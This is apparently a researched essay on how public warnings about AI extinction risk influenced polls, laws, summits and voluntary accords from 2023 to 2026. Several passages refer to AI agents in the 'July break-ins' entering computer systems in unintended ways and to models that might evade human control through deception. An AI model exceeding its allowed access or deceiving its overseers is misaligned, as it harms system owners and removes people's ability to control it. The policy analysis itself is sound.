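In The Argument's poll of May and June 2026, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% expected extinction and also put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to treat AI as a priority.

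Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls had long shown that Americans opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, but the damage to Republicans became clear only after the court overturned it in 2022. If he is right, the public could suddenly start to care much more about AI after a disaster, which would be a bad time to start designing careful laws.

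The title of his piece describes these voters as not caring, which is too strong. Voters could pick only two issues, so they may have chosen the cost of living and health care while still caring a good deal about AI. The question about extinction also gave no date, so some voters may have been thinking of a distant century. And some people who call extinction likely may not believe it firmly enough to act on it, just as many participants in the experiment on AI and jobs agreed to sign a petition and then didn't.

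AI looks far more important when pollsters ask about it alone than when they ask people to rank issues. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. People can call any number of issues important, but they have to choose when ranking them, so a ranking is a better guide to how they might vote.

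Voters may also see no way to act on their fears. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One interview proves little, but it suggests how the inevitability argument could keep AI a low priority for voters, since people who think nobody can stop AI have no reason to choose a candidate who promises to try.

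The 6% figure dates from before the July break-ins and the September warnings, so AI may have become a higher priority since. Claims Journal reported that by the end of September AI was a key issue in the midterm campaign, and that candidates from both parties were running against its expansion. The reasons it gave were data centres and the fear of job losses, not extinction.

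## From warnings to laws, summits and voluntary commitments

Few voters put AI among their top issues, but politicians can act on a warning without waiting for voters. It is hard to show that they did, because companies were lobbying and new products were appearing at the same time, and officials often had plans of their own. Four kinds of evidence help:

- Timing: a warning can have influenced only what came after it, and the case is stronger if officials changed course soon afterwards.
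- Citation: officials may give the warning as a reason, though politicians also quote famous statements to justify what they already wanted to do.
- Access: the people who gave the warning may have met or advised the officials who made the decision. They may also have used their access to ask for something else.
- What would probably have happened anyway: older plans, or some other event large enough to explain the policy, weaken the case.

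The last test matters most, but its results are the least certain. The main rival explanation for what happened in 2023 is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which made politicians pay attention to AI months before the pause letter. Some policies are older than ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the warnings can at most have influenced the rules for general-purpose models that negotiators added later.

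### Washington in 2023

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, eight weeks after the date on the pause letter. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, which he called his own "biggest nightmare in the long term". Altman's reply was about jobs.

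The evening before the hearing, Altman had spoken to about 60 members of the House at a dinner co-hosted by Mike Johnson, who is now Speaker. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed an independent body to license advanced AI, much as Altman had recommended, but Congress did not pass the proposal. ChatGPT's popularity would probably have led to a hearing even without the warnings, but Altman and others who were warning about the most capable models probably had some influence on the licensing proposal.

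President Biden issued the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 October 2023. It applied mainly to government agencies. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any known model had used, had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests, but the order did not restrict what they could train.

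The order listed fraud, bias, lost jobs and national security among its concerns, and did not mention extinction. But its definition of the models that companies had to report included the danger that a model might evade human control through deception. People worried about loss of control also had access to the White House. Altman and Amodei had visited in May, and Politico later reported that researchers at RAND, a think tank, had helped to draft the order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI catastrophes.

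Biden's staff had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in 2022, before ChatGPT, so some executive order on AI was likely anyway. The warnings most plausibly influenced the order's reporting rule for very large models. Bruce Reed, a senior aide, told the Associated Press that Biden had also found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI.

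Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised this on the grounds that the order hindered innovation. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, was one of Trump's closest advisers at the time, but there is no public sign that he tried to save the order. People who are worried about AI can use such access to influence policy, but they may have other priorities.

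### The Bletchley summit

The British government changed course faster. On 29 March 2023, a week after the date on the pause letter, it published a white paper proposing a "pro-innovation" approach with no new AI law for the time being. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and his office's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The extinction statement appeared six days later. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

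That month the government also chose Ian Hogarth to lead its new taskforce on frontier AI. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the Financial Times in April that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". In an October speech, Sunak quoted the extinction statement as a reason to take the danger seriously, but added that people need not lose sleep over it yet.

The timing, the citation and the access all suggest that the warnings mattered. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in technology and might have held an AI conference without the warnings. But without them, it is much harder to explain why he devoted it to the dangers of the most capable models, two months after a white paper with quite different priorities.

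At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to cooperate on research and meet again. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models with the companies' consent. None of this required companies to do anything, and Sunak had said in October that he would not "rush to regulate".

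Some governments soon became less interested in AI safety. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

### What local officials thought

Local politicians' views on AI changed in 2023, as national leaders' views did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and a new sample of 504 between 9 May and 20 June 2023. Both groups answered the same questions. The second survey period included both Altman's testimony and the extinction statement.

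| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

An 18-point rise in a year is large, and it took support among Republicans from a minority to a majority. But the officials' expectations of AI's effects, from more surveillance to a higher risk of great-power war, did not change significantly. Neither did their support for specific policies, such as checking hiring software for bias. If the warnings had frightened officials into supporting regulation, their predictions should have become more pessimistic too.

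The survey could have missed such a change, because it did not ask about extinction or loss of control, and each official saw only some of the questions. Hatz and colleagues consider ChatGPT the most likely cause of the rise, though they can't rule out others. More than half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Many of them may have supported regulation in general without any particular danger in mind.

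State legislators also introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, 440% more than the year before, and enacted 14. Many of these dealt with subjects such as political deepfakes, privacy and police use of AI, which had little to do with the pause letter or the extinction statement.

### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 best shows what the warnings achieved against organised opposition. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over a disaster. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. Musk did too, although the bill would probably have covered his company xAI.

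Other company heads who had warned about extinction were less keen on the bill. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the rules should be federal because AI is important to national security and American competitiveness. Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

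Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller ones might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which again applies mainly to the largest models, so the size rule can't have been his only objection. The bigger difference is that SB 53 demands less of companies, with no compulsory audits, shutdown requirement or new liability for disasters. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for the companies with revenues above $500 million that bear most of the duties.

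After SB 1047, a group of experts Newsom had appointed recommended more transparency, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the group. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while several industry associations opposed it.

The warnings probably helped bring about SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, a danger few legislators would have thought of on their own. Large companies must also give staff an anonymous channel for reporting such risks and may not retaliate against those who use it, much as *A Right to Warn* had requested in 2024. The opponents of SB 1047 are probably largely responsible for how mild the new law is.

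### Trump and the race with China

Federal policy went the other way. In July 2025 the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025) opened with a statement by Trump that national security required "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In June 2026 he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Amodei wanted the order to make testing compulsory.

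Trump did not change his mind when Amodei, Altman and Hassabis called for slower development in September. In a phone call with Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, he called the fears "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. On social media, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, since the same rules could hardly both ruin these companies and protect them.

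Trump's other reason was America's lead over China. But if he is right that the danger is a hoax, the United States would have no reason to slow down even if China stopped. The race with China matters more to someone who accepts that AI is dangerous, as Speaker Johnson seemed to. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but feared that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security.

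The government had shown in June that it could restrain a leading company without waiting for China. Garekar reported that the administration banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law because the United States has no law on AI safety. The ban did not stop Anthropic from training new models, and officials worried about hacking rather than extinction, but it was still the most forceful step the government had taken against a frontier model.

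### The White House accord

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Johnson proposed "one big meeting" between politicians and industry leaders. Two days later Trump was planning to summon the executives. He and Johnson met them at the White House on 29 September, and Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

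The warnings probably helped prompt the meeting, along with alarm over the July break-ins and the midterm elections five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) described local anger about data centres as a political challenge for Republicans. OpenAI disclosed its agents' behaviour on government websites on 25 September, after officials had planned the meeting, so the disclosure can't explain it.

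The break-ins influenced the wording more. The companies promised to try to prevent their AI from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways", and to have independent auditors assess whether it works as its designers intended.

People on both sides of the argument had access to Trump. Amodei was at the meeting, and so were Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Huang and Zuckerberg, who had opposed a coordinated slowdown. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump.

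The one-page accord is, in Trump's words, "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks treated it as more or less settling the matter, although the text allows for future "laws or regulations".

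The companies agreed dates for their promises at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
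| A published timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum standards, set by the company, for those controls | January 2027 |
| If possible, a meeting of independent board members to check compliance | January 2027 |

These commitments are easy to meet. A company can sign a contract with an auditor as late as New Year's Eve, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The company also sets its own standards. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", so they target incidents like those of the summer.

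Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let in outside evaluators, so the accord adds less to their commitments than to those of Meta and Nvidia. Zuckerberg and Huang could agree to it because it does not address the speed of AI development.

The task force may matter more in the long run. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had commissioned a study of three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". Loss of control is therefore on the administration's agenda, even though the president calls it a hoax. But the study will come from the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs.

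### Congress

Members of Congress cited the warnings much more openly than the White House did. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, wanted action to slow AI down "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until companies faced mandatory safeguards and testing (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026).

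Members of Congress had proposed several AI bills within two weeks of Coxon's resignation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed Kennedy's proposal, a safety bill from Hawley and a ban on superintelligence from Sanders. Hawley and Blumenthal, the senators who had questioned Altman in 2023, pressed their leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

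The timing and the citations leave little doubt that the warnings influenced what legislators said and how hard they pushed, but the warnings did not produce a law. By late September, the only action Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Data centres had raised people's bills, so the measure addressed a harm voters could already see.

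In December the bills were still in committee. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described members preparing for the new Congress in January and Sanders telling colleagues that AI was a national emergency. If passed, his ban would be the first American law to forbid a kind of AI because of the danger of superintelligence. It has little chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it.

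### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked other countries to agree that people must always remain in control of AI. His office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He feared that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, a danger that Anthropic had described in June and Amodei in September.

Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and ways to make AI beneficial. Nobody has agreed to it yet, and its aims would not by themselves limit how fast companies develop AI. At home, he will chair a new Cabinet committee. But he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee requested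 in September.

Burnham's focus on danger suggests the warnings influenced him. But he might have proposed something similar even if nobody had called for a slowdown, though with more about jobs and less about control. Britain had already hosted one AI summit and would have needed a theme for its G20 presidency anyway.

### How the inevitability argument works in policy

Company heads and officials often assume that whoever holds back alone will lose ground to rivals, but they disagree about whether this is a reason to regulate. Amodei applies the assumption to companies and concludes that the government should bind all of them at once. Trump and Johnson, who apply it to countries, conclude that binding American companies would help China.

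People who make this argument also tend to pass responsibility to a higher authority. Companies say they need rules that apply to their competitors. When California proposed some, OpenAI replied that the federal government should make them. Federal officials point to China, and Burnham wants international principles before a British law. If everyone waits for a higher authority, nobody will act, because no authority governs the whole world.

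Sacks put the responsibility back on AI companies. He told their heads that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to build it, Superville and Tang reported. He was right that they don't need permission to stop. But antitrust law may restrict what competitors can agree to, and a company that stops alone can't bind the others. If the government tells companies to restrain themselves while treating national restraint as surrender to China, it leaves the collective-action problem unsolved.

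The race argument is stronger against some rules than others. The United States could lose its lead if it paused development for a year, but a requirement to report accidents takes up only some staff time and is very unlikely to have that effect. Yet politicians and companies use the argument against both kinds of rule. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

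The argument that AI development will go ahead anyway doesn't always persuade lawmakers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, although its supporters said that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Less than three months later, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a state AI safety law. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in San Francisco since then.

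### What the measures require

| Measure | Legally binding? | What it requires | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Yes, until Trump revoked it | Companies report very large training runs and test results | Little or none |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | Governments cooperate on research into risks | None |
| SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Yes | Companies publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers | Little |
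| Ban on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Yes | Anthropic withholds the models | Delayed their use by about two weeks |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Companies set up controls and hire auditors | None directly |
| Sanders and Casar's proposal, September 2026 | Only if Congress passes it | Nobody develops superintelligence | Would stop the most advanced work |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Not yet negotiated | Oversight, disclosure and independent checks | None so far |

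No government has made a company train its models more slowly. The delays that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 were their own decisions.

Biden's order and SB 53 could still make a slowdown easier to enforce later, because they made companies disclose more about their models. Such rules could also have the opposite effect if politicians feel that passing a mild law has dealt with the problem.

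### Which policies the warnings helped to cause

The case that the warnings influenced policy is strongest for the Bletchley summit and the British institute that came out of it. Sunak met the people giving the warnings, quoted them and appointed one of their allies, and his government had shown no sign in March 2023 of planning either the summit or the institute.

SB 53 has the next strongest link to the warnings. Its predecessor came partly from the organisers of the extinction statement, and SB 53's rules on loss of control and whistleblowers match what people in the industry had been asking for. The reporting rule in Biden's order is plausibly third, though his officials had several other reasons to want information about powerful models. The White House meeting of September 2026 probably would not have taken place that month without the calls for a slowdown, but the break-ins and the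 election contributed at least as much to the resulting accord.

There is little reason to think the warnings led to the EU's AI Act as a whole, the state laws on deepfakes or the June ban on Anthropic's models. The change among local officials could have come from the warnings, ChatGPT or both.

The warnings did not prevent the veto of SB 1047 or the repeal of Biden's order, and they have not persuaded Congress to pass a law. Politicians responded most readily with measures that demanded little of them or the companies, such as a summit, a research institute or a voluntary accord. When a proposal threatened to impose serious burdens, industry lobbying and the race with China usually mattered more than the warnings. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, but his company, OpenAI, opposed SB 1047 a year later, which could have given legislators reason to question how seriously to take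 his warning.
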